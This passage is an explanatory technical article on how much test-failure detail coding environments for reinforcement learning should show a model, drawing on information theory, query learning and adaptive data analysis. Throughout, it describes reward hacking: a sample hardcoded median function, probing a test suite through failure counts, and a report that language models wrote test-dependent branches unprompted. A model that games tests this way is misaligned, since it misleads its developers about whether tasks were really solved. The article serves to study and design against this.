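# How Much Failure Detail a Coding Environment Should Show the Model It Trains

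## What a coding environment can report after a failed test

A coding environment is software used to train a language model to write programs. It has four parts: a task, a sandbox (an isolated process where unreliable code can run safely), a set of tests, and the code that runs the tests and returns messages and a score. AI developers use these environments for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model writes a program, the environment runs the tests and returns a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that programs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

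Each test runs the program on an input and compares its output with the expected one. The environment's designer decides how much of a failed comparison the policy sees. Some environments return nothing, some return only the word "fail", and others print the input, the expected and actual outputs, and the lines of source code involved. Extra detail helps the policy find its mistake, but it also helps the policy write a program that passes those particular tests without doing the task correctly.

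### From the task text to the weight update

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete training loop built at Meta. The policy reads a competitive programming problem and writes a Python program, which the environment runs on a few public tests. If any test fails, the environment adds a message about the failures to the conversation. The policy then writes a new program with the problem and all earlier programs and messages in view. This repeats until the public tests pass or the policy has written three programs. The environment then runs the last program on private tests. The reward is +1 if every public and private test passes and −1 if any fails, with a penalty of 0.2 for a response that contains no valid code. Proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm, uses these rewards to update the policy's weights.

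*Beyond Binary* (2026) puts such a loop into symbols. Let $x$ be the task text, $y_t$ the program that the policy writes at turn $t$, and $o_t$ the message that follows it. Before writing program $t$, the policy reads

$$s_t = (x, y_1, o_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The loop stops when a program passes the tests or when the policy has used its $T$ turns. With $T=1$, the policy writes one program and never reads a test result, so the detail in the message cannot affect what it writes. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes both single-turn training scored by unit tests and multi-turn training in which the model acts in an environment over many steps.

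Self-repair means revising a failed program after reading feedback on it. The alternative is resampling, or writing a new program from the task alone. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, used resampling as the baseline for self-repair, because the computation used for each repair could instead generate a new program.

### What the policy reads and what updates its weights

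The environment returns information from the tests through two channels. The observation channel is the text the policy reads while it works, including test output. The reward channel is the number used to update the policy's weights afterwards, and the policy need not read it.

Standard software keeps the observation separate from the reward. In Gymnasium, a library that defines a common interface for reinforcement learning, each step of the *Env* class returns the two as separate items, along with a diagnostics field that can hold variables the observation leaves out. OpenEnv, an interface for language-model agents described in Hugging Face's *Core API*, also returns them in separate fields at each step. But its basic observation object has its own reward field, so a developer who pasted the whole object into the prompt would accidentally include the reward in what the model sees.

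The feedback a policy reads and the reward it receives can come from entirely different tests. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs every program on all the tests but shows the policy only one failing public test. The reward is the share of hidden tests that pass, and the policy sees neither that share nor the remaining tests.

A test is visible if the policy can read its contents or detailed results. It is hidden if the policy cannot read its contents, though the policy may still learn the result. Reward tests are whichever tests set the reward. Chen and colleagues used hidden tests for this, while Gehring and colleagues required the code to pass both the public and the private tests. Gehring and colleagues used two sets because, if the inputs and outputs are fixed, a policy can copy expected outputs from the feedback into its next answer, and held-out tests guard against this.

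The reward number itself usually takes one of two forms, which *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) sets side by side. If $s_k(y)$ is 1 when program $y$ passes test $k$ and 0 when it fails, the pass rate over $K$ tests is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y).$$

A pass-rate reward equals $r$, the fraction of tests passed, while a binary reward is given only when $r=1$. A program that passes seven of ten tests therefore receives 0.7 under the first scheme and nothing under the second, regardless of what the policy has read about the failures.

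*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes an important exception to this separation, in which training uses the failure message in the weight update itself. After a failed attempt, the same model goes over its program again with the error message in the prompt and computes how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) now is. The update then lowers the probability of tokens that the message makes less likely and raises that of better alternatives. The wording of the message therefore affects the weights even though the policy never has to write a second program. With this kind of training, the level of detail matters even when $T=1$.

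### One bug at eight feedback levels

The feedback level is how much the environment reports about a failed test run. A small example shows the range. Suppose the task is to write a function `median(xs)` that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the policy writes this:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The program is correct for lists of odd length. For lists of even length, it returns the upper of the two middle elements instead of their average, which is the usual definition, so `median([1, 2, 3, 10])` gives 3 where the test expects 2.5. The mistake is a natural one. The policy has written the high median, which Python's *statistics* module provides as a separate function, while the module's `median` uses the "mean of middle two" method. Suppose the environment has ten tests and the program fails three, all on lists of even length.

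| Feedback level | Text the policy reads | Help with the bug | Enough to hardcode this test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No execution | nothing, or "try again" | none | no |
| Verdict | `fail` | something is wrong | no |
| Failure count | `3 of 10 failed` | most cases work | no |
| Test names | `failed: test_even_length, test_two_elements, test_even_negatives` | even lengths look suspect | no |
| Assertion message | `for an even-length list, average the two middle elements` | the missing rule | no |
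| Values without input | `expected 2.5, got 3` | a number to explain | only crudely |
| Values with input | `median([1, 2, 3, 10]): expected 2.5, got 3` | a worked example | yes |
| Full traceback | the report printed below | a worked example and the test's source | yes |

A verdict is a bare pass or fail for the whole run. An assertion is the line in a test that states what must hold, and its author can attach a message for the case where it does not. A traceback is the interpreter's report of the calls and source lines that led to an error. For the median bug, pytest, a common Python testing tool, would print something close to this:

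```
    def test_even_length():
>       assert median([1, 2, 3, 10]) == 2.5
E       assert 3 == 2.5
E        +  where 3 = median([1, 2, 3, 10])

test_median.py:14: AssertionError
```

The line that the report marks is in the test, and nothing in it points to `xs[len(xs) // 2]`, where the fault is. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, explain why this happens with wrong answers in general: a wrong answer breaks no rule of the language, so the interpreter raises no error until the test compares the values, and the traceback names the same assertion wherever the fault is. By contrast, calling `median([])` would crash with an index error on the faulty function's last line, and the traceback would quote that line.

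The environment can go beyond the traceback and report an execution trace, a record of variable values while the program ran. Adnan and Kuhn write these values into the program as comments, so the policy would read something like `xs = sorted(xs)  # xs = [1, 2, 3, 10]`.

Real environments seldom use only one level of detail. Gehring and colleagues print the input, the expected output and the actual output for a wrong answer, a stack trace for a crash, and only a short notice when a program runs out of time or memory. One of the benchmarks Adnan and Kuhn used shows the values for visible tests but reports only that "a hidden test failed" for hidden ones.

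An environment can also show more detail than its designer intended. One pytest command-line option sets the traceback to long, short, one line or none, and another adds the values of local variables. But the sample reports in pytest's *How to write and report assertions in tests* end with a one-line summary that repeats the comparison, such as `assert 3 == 2.5`, so a designer who removes the traceback but keeps the summary still shows the expected value. Pytest also prints the values alongside any message the test's author wrote, so an environment meant to return only the message has to strip out the rest.

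### The honest repair and the hardcoded one

The honest repair averages the two middle elements when the length is even:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    n = len(xs)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return xs[n // 2]
    return (xs[n // 2 - 1] + xs[n // 2]) / 2
```

Hardcoding means returning the expected values of particular tests instead of computing them by a general method:

```python
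def median(xs):
    if xs == [1, 2, 3, 10]:
        return 2.5
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The policy can make the honest repair at every level, even when its program isn't run, because the task text specifies a median and the policy can reread its own code. The level only affects how likely the policy is to find that repair. Hardcoding depends much more on the level, because to write the special case the policy needs an input to recognize and a value to return. The first level in the table that supplies both is the one that prints the values with the input.

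A policy can still special-case a test when the failure message leaves out the input. From "expected 2.5, got 3", it could write a rule that turns any answer of 3 into 2.5. That passes the failing test but breaks `median([1, 3, 5])`, unless the policy restricts the rule to lists of even length. A program can also print its own argument. OpenEnv includes standard output in the result of a code run, and an environment that passes this text on to the policy reveals its test inputs at any nominal feedback level. For the median, the input is all a policy needs, because it can work out 2.5 by itself. On a hard problem, where the policy lacks the algorithm, seeing the expected value helps far more.

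How much reward hardcoding gets depends on which tests set the reward. Suppose six of the ten tests are visible and four are hidden, and two of the three failures are among the visible six. A program with special cases for those two passes all six visible tests and three of the four hidden ones. The held-out gap is the pass rate on a task's visible tests minus the pass rate on its hidden tests, so here it is 100% − 75%, or 25 percentage points. The honest repair passes all ten tests, so its gap is zero. If only the visible tests set the reward, both programs get full reward and training reinforces them equally. If all ten tests set it, the hardcoded program gets 0.9 under a pass-rate reward (up from 0.7 for the original bug) and zero under a binary one. A held-out gap does not prove hardcoding, because an honest program can also fail on a case that the visible tests don't cover.

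### Why the levels are not a ladder

The rows of the table don't each include everything in the rows above, because what an assertion message reveals depends on who wrote it. "For an even-length list, average the two middle elements" states the missing rule without revealing a test. The input `[1, 2, 3, 10]` and expected output 2.5 reveal a test but leave the model to guess the rule, since a mean that drops the smallest and largest elements would also give 2.5. A message that reads "wrong median" adds almost nothing to "fail", and a test name like `test_even_length` is much more helpful.

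Olausson and colleagues have some evidence that a written explanation can add a good deal to raw output. They gave GPT-4 its failed programs, the error messages and an explanation of what had gone wrong. The repaired programs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when GPT-4 wrote the explanation itself, and 52.6% of the time when human programmers wrote it. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of assertion messages, because the programmers could see the faulty program they were explaining, whereas someone writing a test has to write a single message in advance to cover every program that might fail it.

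*FeedbackEval* (2025), a benchmark for program repair, mixes several kinds of feedback: a fixed message such as "The code is wrong", test output with the expected outcomes, compiler feedback, and guidance in ordinary language. These differ in both what they describe and how much information they contain. No single number ranks them, although measures of information can make parts of the comparison exact.

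### Which level, for which tests, for how many attempts

A designer therefore has to choose three settings that interact. Gehring and colleagues show the values for every failing public test and allow the model three programs. Chen and colleagues show one failing public test at a time, as they say programming contest sites do. They train with at most three turns but evaluate with up to eight. Adnan and Kuhn allow a first program and five repairs.

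The number of attempts matters because each failed attempt gives the model another message. Suppose the environment can show any of the ten median tests but prints only one failing test per run, with its input and expected value. A policy that only hardcodes answers would add one special case to each of its second, third and fourth programs, and the fourth would pass all ten tests without averaging anything. A limit of three programs would stop it at nine out of ten, where a binary reward would be 0 and a pass-rate reward would be 0.9.

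## How much each level reveals about the bug and about the test

A failure message contains information about both the fault in the program and the contents of the test. A designer wants it to reveal a lot about the fault and little about the test. Revealing more about the fault doesn't have to mean revealing more about the test. For example, the assertion message for the median bug gave the missing rule without giving away a test.

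### Information about the fault

Adnan and Kuhn treat the fault as one unknown line $L$ among $n$ candidate lines. The entropy $H(L)$ is the uncertainty about which line it is, in bits. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so five bits are enough to single out one of 32 equally likely lines. If feedback $o$ reduces the uncertainty to $H(L \mid o)$, it has supplied

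$$I(L;o) = H(L) - H(L \mid o)$$

bits, a quantity called the mutual information.

Running the program on a test input produces an execution trace $\tau$. The returned value $y$ is the end of that trace, and the verdict $b$ is the result of comparing $y$ with the expected value $y^*$. Each item follows by calculation from the one before it, and a calculation can lose information about the fault but cannot create any. This is the data-processing inequality, and for a fixed test it gives

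$$I(L;b) \le I(L;y) \le I(L;\tau).$$

Suppose a programmer cannot see the code of a colleague's median function but knows it has one of four equally likely faults. The uncertainty about the fault is two bits. The test calls the function on `[1, 2, 3, 10]` and expects 2.5.

| Fault | List from which the function takes the middle | Returned value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| never sorts the list | `[1, 2, 3, 10]` | 2.5 | pass |
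| returns the upper middle element | `[1, 2, 3, 10]` | 3 | fail |
| returns the lower middle element | `[1, 2, 3, 10]` | 2 | fail |
| drops the largest element first | `[1, 2, 3]` | 2 | fail |

A pass identifies the missing sort as the bug, but a failure leaves three candidates, so the verdict supplies 0.81 bits on average. The returned value supplies 1.5 bits, because a return value of 2 still leaves two candidates. The trace, which also shows the list shrinking to three elements, supplies the full two bits.

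Verdicts usually do much worse than in this example, because a policy seldom asks such well-balanced questions. Adnan and Kuhn consider 1,000 candidate edits, exactly one of them correct and all equally likely. Finding the right one takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. Ten verdicts could just about supply that if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. But a policy that tries a single edit gets a pass with probability 1/1000 and a failure otherwise, and the information in that verdict is only

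$$\tfrac{1}{1000}\log_2 1000 + \tfrac{999}{1000}\log_2\tfrac{1000}{999} \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}.$$

Nearly all of this average comes from the rare correct guess. After a failure, 999 candidates remain and the uncertainty has fallen by about 0.0014 bits. A policy working through the list would need about 500 attempts on average. Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most of the guidance has to come from the model's prior expectations, the structure of the edit, or richer feedback. The uniform prior makes this a pessimistic case, since a capable model that rereads its median function will not assign equal probability to all 1,000 edits.

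The inequality also needs care at the top end. Unlike the programmer in the example, a policy can reread the code, because it wrote it. If the policy also has the test input, it could in principle work out every value in the trace, so strictly speaking the trace saves it calculation but gives it no new information. Adnan and Kuhn estimate the saving with a simple model in which a language model that simulates each step of a program correctly with probability 0.98 gets through 50 steps without an error only about 36% of the time. They distinguish the information in a message from what a limited reader can extract from it. The amount the reader can extract may even fall as the message gets longer, for example when a long trace distracts the model from the relevant part.

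The chain omits the expected value, which comes from the test rather than the program's run, and the inequality assumes it is known. Without it, a policy can't tell from the returned value 3 that anything is wrong, so "got 3" on its own could help less than "fail", even though the chain ranks the returned value above the verdict. The inequality also doesn't cover hardcoding, because it compares only bits of information about $L$, and a policy can hardcode a test without knowing where the fault is.

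### Yes-or-no answers and counterexamples

Learning theorists have shown that a learner can need exponentially more queries when it receives only verdicts than when it also sees an example it got wrong. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies a learner that has to identify an unknown set, such as the inputs for which some rule holds. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete description of the set and finds out whether it is exactly right. If it is wrong, the learner also receives a counterexample, an input that the description misclassifies. A restricted equivalence query returns only the yes or no. A pass/fail verdict on code resembles the answer to a restricted query, and a failing test shown with its input and expected value resembles a counterexample.

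Angluin's exponential case uses simple logical formulas, and is equivalent to a combination lock with $n$ switches. Exactly one of the $2^n$ settings opens the lock, and the learner has to write a function that returns true only for that setting. With yes-or-no answers, a wrong guess eliminates only one setting, so the learner may need $2^n - 1$ guesses, even if it can also ask about individual settings.

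With counterexamples, the learner can first propose a function that never returns true. That function is wrong on only one input, so the counterexample has to be the setting that opens the lock, and the second proposal is correct. Angluin's general method, which also handles locks where some switches don't matter, needs at most $2n+1$ queries. For 20 switches, that is at most 41, compared with up to 1,048,575 yes-or-no guesses.

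The learner in this example succeeds by copying a test input into its function. This works for the lock because the input is the whole rule, but copying an input into a median function would only add a special case without implementing the rule. The counterexample is therefore as useful to a policy that hardcodes test cases as to one that tries to solve the task.

Some counterexamples are useless, though, so it matters which failing input the learner gets. If every proposal has to name exactly one setting, the learner can no longer propose "never true". The counterexample may then always be the setting the learner just named. This is a valid counterexample because the proposal misclassifies it, but the learner again needs $2^n - 1$ queries.

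The number of counterexamples a learner needs also depends on what it may propose. Angluin describes a majority-vote strategy for a learner that can propose anything, as a policy writing code can. The learner keeps a list of the remaining candidates and proposes a function that answers each input the way most of them do. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of the list, so ten are enough for 1,000 candidates. Angluin points out that keeping such a list explicitly is infeasible in most domains.

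Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues later characterized what is efficiently learnable under every combination of Angluin's query types, with and without counterexamples. For language-model agents, *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) similarly shows that learning from feedback in words can, in certain environments, be exponentially more efficient than learning from reward alone. The guarantees assume that the feedback is unbiased, that the agent can interpret it, and that the correct hypothesis is among those the agent considers.

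All of these results concern what can happen, and Angluin's lower bounds assume the worst possible target. A language model has already learned what a median is and may need no counterexample.

An equivalence query also checks a proposed program against every possible input, which no test suite can do. Angluin substitutes a batch of random tests, drawn fresh for each program. If a tester wants to be 95% sure of never accepting a program that errs on more than 1% of inputs, the first program has to pass about 370 tests and the second about 440. A typical coding environment instead has one suite per task and reuses it for every program.

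### Counting the programs a policy could end with

Reusing tests creates a problem because the policy's later programs depend on the tests that score them. The size of the problem depends on how many different messages the environment can return.

Suppose the environment has $n$ hidden tests, drawn independently from a large population of tests. The true pass rate $p(f)$ of a program $f$ is its pass rate on the whole population, and the observed pass rate $\hat p(f)$ is its pass rate on the $n$ tests. The policy submits $k$ programs, receives one of $m$ possible messages after each, and then writes its final program.

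If the policy is deterministic, the messages alone settle what it writes. So before anyone draws the tests, one could list every program that the policy might end with, one for each sequence of messages, or at most $m^k$ in total. The programs on this list don't depend on the tests. For each of them, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, gives

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p(f) - p(f)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

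The tests decide which program on the list the policy ends with, but it is always one of them. The probability that any of them is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, $2m^k e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat p(f) - p(f)| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\ln m + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

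for the final program. With 1,000 tests, ten messages and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound comes out as follows.

| Message after each program | Possible messages $m$ | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.04 |
| verdict | 2 | 0.07 |
| failure count | 1,001 | 0.19 |
| result of every test | $2^{1000}$ | 1.86 |

Two pass rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the last row does not limit the difference. When the environment shows results for every test, the formula exceeds 1 after three messages.

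The argument comes from adaptive data analysis, where analysts choose each new analysis based on earlier results from the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a general form of it. If every fixed analysis goes wrong with probability at most $\beta$, an analysis chosen after reading one of $M$ possible messages goes wrong with probability at most $M\beta$.

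In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) applies the same reasoning to a loop that has a language model repeatedly revise a GPU program and keeps each revision that scores better. With ten rounds and only three test configurations, the bound exceeds the range of possible scores, even at one bit per round. Reducing it to a tenth of that range would take about 530 configurations at one bit per round, or about 67,000 with the detailed speed measurements the loop actually returned.

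The bound depends on how many different messages the environment can return, not on how long they are. Suppose an author writes eight hints for the median task before anyone draws the tests, each a full paragraph about a common mistake, and the environment returns whichever hint best fits the failure. Then $m$ is 8 and the bound is 0.11, not far above the figure for a bare verdict. The hints can contain a lot of information about the task because it comes from the author, not from the hidden tests. Only the choice of hint depends on the tests, and that choice carries at most three bits.

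### What the bound assumes and where it is loose

The argument still holds when the policy is random, provided that the random numbers are independent of the tests, because one can fix those numbers in advance, apply the argument, and then average over them. The other assumptions are harder to meet.

For the bound to hold, the tests have to be independent draws from the population that defines the true pass rate. Test writers usually pick edge cases on purpose, and several tests may probe the same one, as with the three even-length failures in the median example. Suites also tend to have far fewer than 1,000 tests. With ten tests, the bound is 0.43 before the policy has read any message.

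The bound also requires that information from the tests reach the policy only through the messages. Printed output and running times count as messages if the policy can read them. Anything the policy's weights have absorbed from earlier attempts at the same task also counts, so the bound covers one attempt and not a training run.

Within those assumptions, the bound is often much too pessimistic. One example is a loop that returns only verdicts and stops at the first pass. The policy gets another message only if every earlier one was "fail", so each round has just one possible history, and the policy has a single list of 11 programs rather than a tree with more than a thousand branches. A program with a true pass rate below 99.4% has less than a 0.25% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests, so the chance that any such program among the 11 passes is less than 3%. If one of the 11 does pass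 the whole suite, its true pass rate is therefore very likely within 0.006 of its observed rate, whereas the general formula allows a gap of 0.07.

Counting also treats all messages as equally informative, even though a policy whose programs fail between zero and five tests sees at most six of the 1,001 possible failure counts. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites a result by Russo and Zou that instead uses the mutual information between the data and the output, which measures only how much the output reveals about the data. This gives a weaker guarantee because it limits the average gap. Dwork and colleagues note that limiting mutual information is not enough to make bad outcomes very improbable.

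The formula is especially crude for messages that print one failing test with its input and values. So many messages are possible that the bound is useless, yet ten messages print at most ten of the 1,000 tests. A finer count treats the printed tests separately. Once their positions and contents are fixed, the final program is fixed too, and the other 990 tests are still fresh evidence about it. There are at most $1001^{10}$ sequences of positions, the same number as for failure counts, so the gap on the unprinted tests is at most about 0.19. Hardcoding the printed tests adds at most 10/1,000, for a total of about 0.20. With ten tests and three messages, the hardcoding term alone is 3/10, or 0.3, which matches the earlier example of a policy that passes the whole median suite with three special cases.

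The counting bound is roughly right, however, for a policy that tries to exploit the feedback. Gallego proves that one bit per round is enough to open a gap that grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$, the same rate as in the formula. In a simplified version of the construction, the policy divides all possible inputs into 20 equally common groups and pairs them off. In each round, it submits two programs, one that is correct only on the first group of a pair and one that is correct only on the second, and the environment reports which passed more tests. After ten rounds, the policy knows which group in each pair has more tests in the suite. It then writes a program that is correct on those ten groups and wrong on the others. The program's true pass rate is exactly 50%, but its observed rate on 1,000 tests averages about 54%.

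Nobody would write such a program for honest reasons, but the code it depends on, which changes its behavior according to which test is running, is easy to produce. The language models in Gallego's experiments wrote such branches without being told to game the score.

### Limiting feedback from a reused test set

Data scientists ran into this problem when they reused a holdout set, the data they keep back to check a model. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst whose data had 10,000 random attributes and labels set by coin flips, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst checked attributes one at a time against the holdout set, kept 500 that seemed to correlate with the label, and combined them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the same holdout set.

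Their remedy, Thresholdout, answers questions about the holdout set while revealing very little of it. In a coding environment, the visible tests would serve as the training data and the hidden tests as the holdout set. After each program, Thresholdout would compare the two pass rates. If they were close, it would return the visible pass rate, so the policy would learn only that the hidden one was similar. Otherwise, it would return the hidden pass rate with random noise added and deduct one from a fixed budget.

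The number of questions a reusable holdout set can answer grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number of questions that reveal overfitting stays below roughly the square of that size. The experiment used 10,000 holdout examples and a threshold of 0.04. With ten hidden tests, a single failure changes the pass rate by 0.1, so a threshold of 0.04 would mean little.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a similar mechanism for the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. They first showed that a contestant who knows nothing about the problem can climb a leaderboard that reports exact scores. The contestant submits $k$ random sets of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that scored above half, and takes a majority vote among them. On a test of $n$ questions, the vote scores better than chance by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019),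 in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that the attack is weaker when questions have more than two possible answers. It may therefore be weaker on coding tasks, where a test may expect any number or string.

If a new score beats the previous best by a margin $\eta$, the Ladder releases it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Since scores run from 0 to 1, there can be only about $1/\eta$ improvements, however many submissions arrive. Blum and Hardt show that $(1/\eta + 2)\log_2(4t/\eta)$ bits are enough to describe any history of $t$ rounds, and then apply the counting argument.

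With a margin of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the formula gives about 183 bits, whereas 1,000 exact failure counts on a suite of 1,000 tests could carry almost 10,000. For ten rounds, it gives 104 bits, slightly more than the 100 bits in ten exact counts. The Ladder therefore helps in long searches but offers little to an environment that allows only a handful of attempts.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that modify themselves and test each change on a fixed benchmark. The agent learns only whether each change was accepted. If five of the first 199 changes were accepted, there are about 2.5 billion possible sequences of answers, which takes about 31 bits to encode, compared with 199 bits if any sequence of yes-or-no answers were possible. The method requires stronger evidence as the number of possible sequences grows.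 In experiments with 200 rounds, it reduced the share of accepted changes that were not real improvements to zero, from as much as 20.7% under other methods, with almost no loss in final performance.

In practice, reusing a test set seems to cause less overfitting than the worst case suggests. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people who only check whether their latest submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.

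But Allouah and Duchi show that this protection depends on having a single score. When a benchmark reports several criteria, many more submissions are the best so far under some weighting of them, and each one reveals new information. A number of criteria proportional to $\log k$ is enough to raise the number of test examples needed for $k$ submissions, at a fixed accuracy, from the order of $\log k$ to the order of $\sqrt{k}$.

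They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. When the feedback covered several criteria, the attacker's entry ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in an average of 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the feedback was only an overall score. Separate results for each test also give feedback on several criteria. If a program fails more tests than its predecessor but passes one that every earlier program failed, these results give the policy new information to use, while a leaderboard that tracked only the best total would show no change.

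## Pass or fail, failure counts and test names

An environment that runs every test produces a list of pass or fail results, one per test. *Beyond Binary* builds rewards from this list, and the environment can also use it to build messages. A verdict reduces the list to a single pass or fail, a failure count gives the number of failed tests, and named results give the whole list with each test's name. None of these messages includes a test's input or expected value unless the test's name contains one.

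The median function from earlier, which returns the upper middle element of an even-length list, shows what each message leaves out. It fails three of its ten tests. Suppose that `test_even_length` and `test_even_negatives` both use lists of four numbers. Suppose also that the other seven tests use odd-length lists of distinct numbers, one of them a list with a single number. The policy might try any of these changes:

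| Program | Verdict | Failure count | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| original, never averages | `fail` | 3 of 10 | `test_even_length`, `test_two_elements`, `test_even_negatives` |
| averages the middle two only in lists of two | `fail` | 2 of 10 | `test_even_length`, `test_even_negatives` |
| averages only in lists of two or four | `pass` | 0 of 10 | none |
| averages in every list | `fail` | 6 of 10 | six tests on odd-length lists |
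| averages in every even-length list | `pass` | 0 of 10 | none |

### A verdict supports only another try

A verdict takes little compute, because the environment can stop at the first failing test. But three of the five programs in the table get the same `fail`. If the policy averages in lists of two and gets `fail` again, the verdict gives no evidence for keeping the change, even though it fixed a test. If the policy averages in every list and gets `fail`, it may remove the averaging, even though the program lacks only the check for even length. It can only reread the task and its code, and try again.

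Retrying alone helps a good deal. Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, gave language models 440 incorrect programs from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repaired 53.2% of them on the first attempt and 78.6% after up to ten more revisions, with no hints about what was wrong. Qwen3 Coder 30B went from 35.9% to 57.7%.

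Models seem to gain little from reading the verdict, and reading it next to the failed program can make their retries worse. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested small Qwen2.5-Coder models on 378 Python tasks, with up to eight retries per task. On each retry, the model saw either the task alone or the task with its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect. The environment stopped after a pass in both conditions, so it used the verdict even when the model never read it. Showing the notice and failed program lowered the final success rate from 74.9% to 68.8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 77.8% to 70.9% for the one with 3 billion. With 7 billion parameters, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Models that saw their previous program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started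 from the task alone.

Most of the harm seems to come from the failed program rather than the notice of failure. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found no detectable difference when small code models received a failure instruction without the code. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated the two in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. After one failed proof, each model had four tries at each problem.

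| What the model read besides the theorem and a request for a correct proof | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 problems |
|---|---|---|
| nothing more | 45 | 34 |
| failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| failure notice and its own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| failure notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

The models often copied their own failed proof word for word, and almost stopped doing so when they saw a proof of another theorem instead. Much of Qwen's loss came from 50 problems whose failed proofs used outdated syntax, which the model then repeated.

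The training loop in *RLEF* keeps earlier programs in the conversation, so a model given only a verdict there would still see its failed program. These results suggest that an environment returning only verdicts should restart the policy from the task text. Adnan and Kuhn likewise found that repairing a program was no more productive than sampling a new one when the only feedback was that a hidden test had failed.

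This evidence has two limits. First, Verma found that the penalty shrank as the quality of the first attempts rose, so a strong model may lose little. Second, none of these experiments trained a model to work from verdicts. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) did so on reasoning problems, using messages such as "Let's try again" after wrong answers, and improved accuracy over several turns by up to 14%. The messages contain nothing about the mistake, so the models must have learned to respond better to being wrong.

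### A count shows whether the last edit helped

To report a count, the environment has to run the whole suite. A single count gives a rough idea of the problem. `10 of 10 failed` often means a syntax error or a misnamed function, while `3 of 10 failed` suggests an overlooked case. Two counts in a row are more useful, because the policy can keep a change if the number of failures falls and undo it if the number rises. For example, if the policy adds averaging for lists of two and the count falls from three to two, it can keep that change.

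The same procedure works when a policy adds special cases. If it averages only for lists of two numbers, and then also for lists of four, it goes from three failures to two, then to none. Its program is still wrong for a list of six numbers. A pass-or-fail verdict would also have accepted the final program, but would not have shown that the first step helped.

A policy can even use counts to find out what is in the suite. It changes the answer for one input and leaves everything else alone:

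- If the count falls, a test uses that input and the new answer is right.
- If the count rises, a test uses that input and the old answer was right.
- If the count stays the same, either no test uses that input or both answers are wrong.

If a function returns only true or false, the policy can use the failure count to learn the expected value of any test whose input it can guess. The counting bound in the previous section was looser for counts than for verdicts because counts carry this extra information.

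Failure counts can also mislead a policy that doesn't game them. A program that averages in every list is nearly right, but it raises the count from three to six. A policy that keeps only changes that lower the count would reject that program and keep the special case for lists of two.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* measured how often this kind of reversal happens. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, compared failed programs with a correct solution to the same task and sorted them into those that needed only small fixes and those with a fundamentally wrong approach, such as an algorithm that was too slow. In 116 of the 318 tasks that had both kinds (36.5%), the best-scoring program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring program that needed only small fixes. In one task, each cell of a grid had to contain the product of all the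 other cells, modulo 12345. A program that multiplied everything together and divided by each cell passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it time out. A program with a more promising approach scored lower because of a logical error. These classifications depend on DeepSeek-R1's judgment, and the programs were separate attempts, not successive edits of one program.

Using the pass rate as the reward worked no better than using a plain pass or fail. In four comparisons across three models, it changed the share of test problems solved in one attempt by between −2.2 and +0.3 percentage points.

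A count also shows only the net change. If an edit fixes `test_two_elements` but breaks the test with a single number, the count is `3 of 10 failed` both before and after. Le and colleagues tracked individual tests while eight models revised their programs, and found that the average revision broke 2% to 10% of the suite. A count hides these new failures whenever the same edit fixes at least as many other tests.

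### Names show which behavior fails

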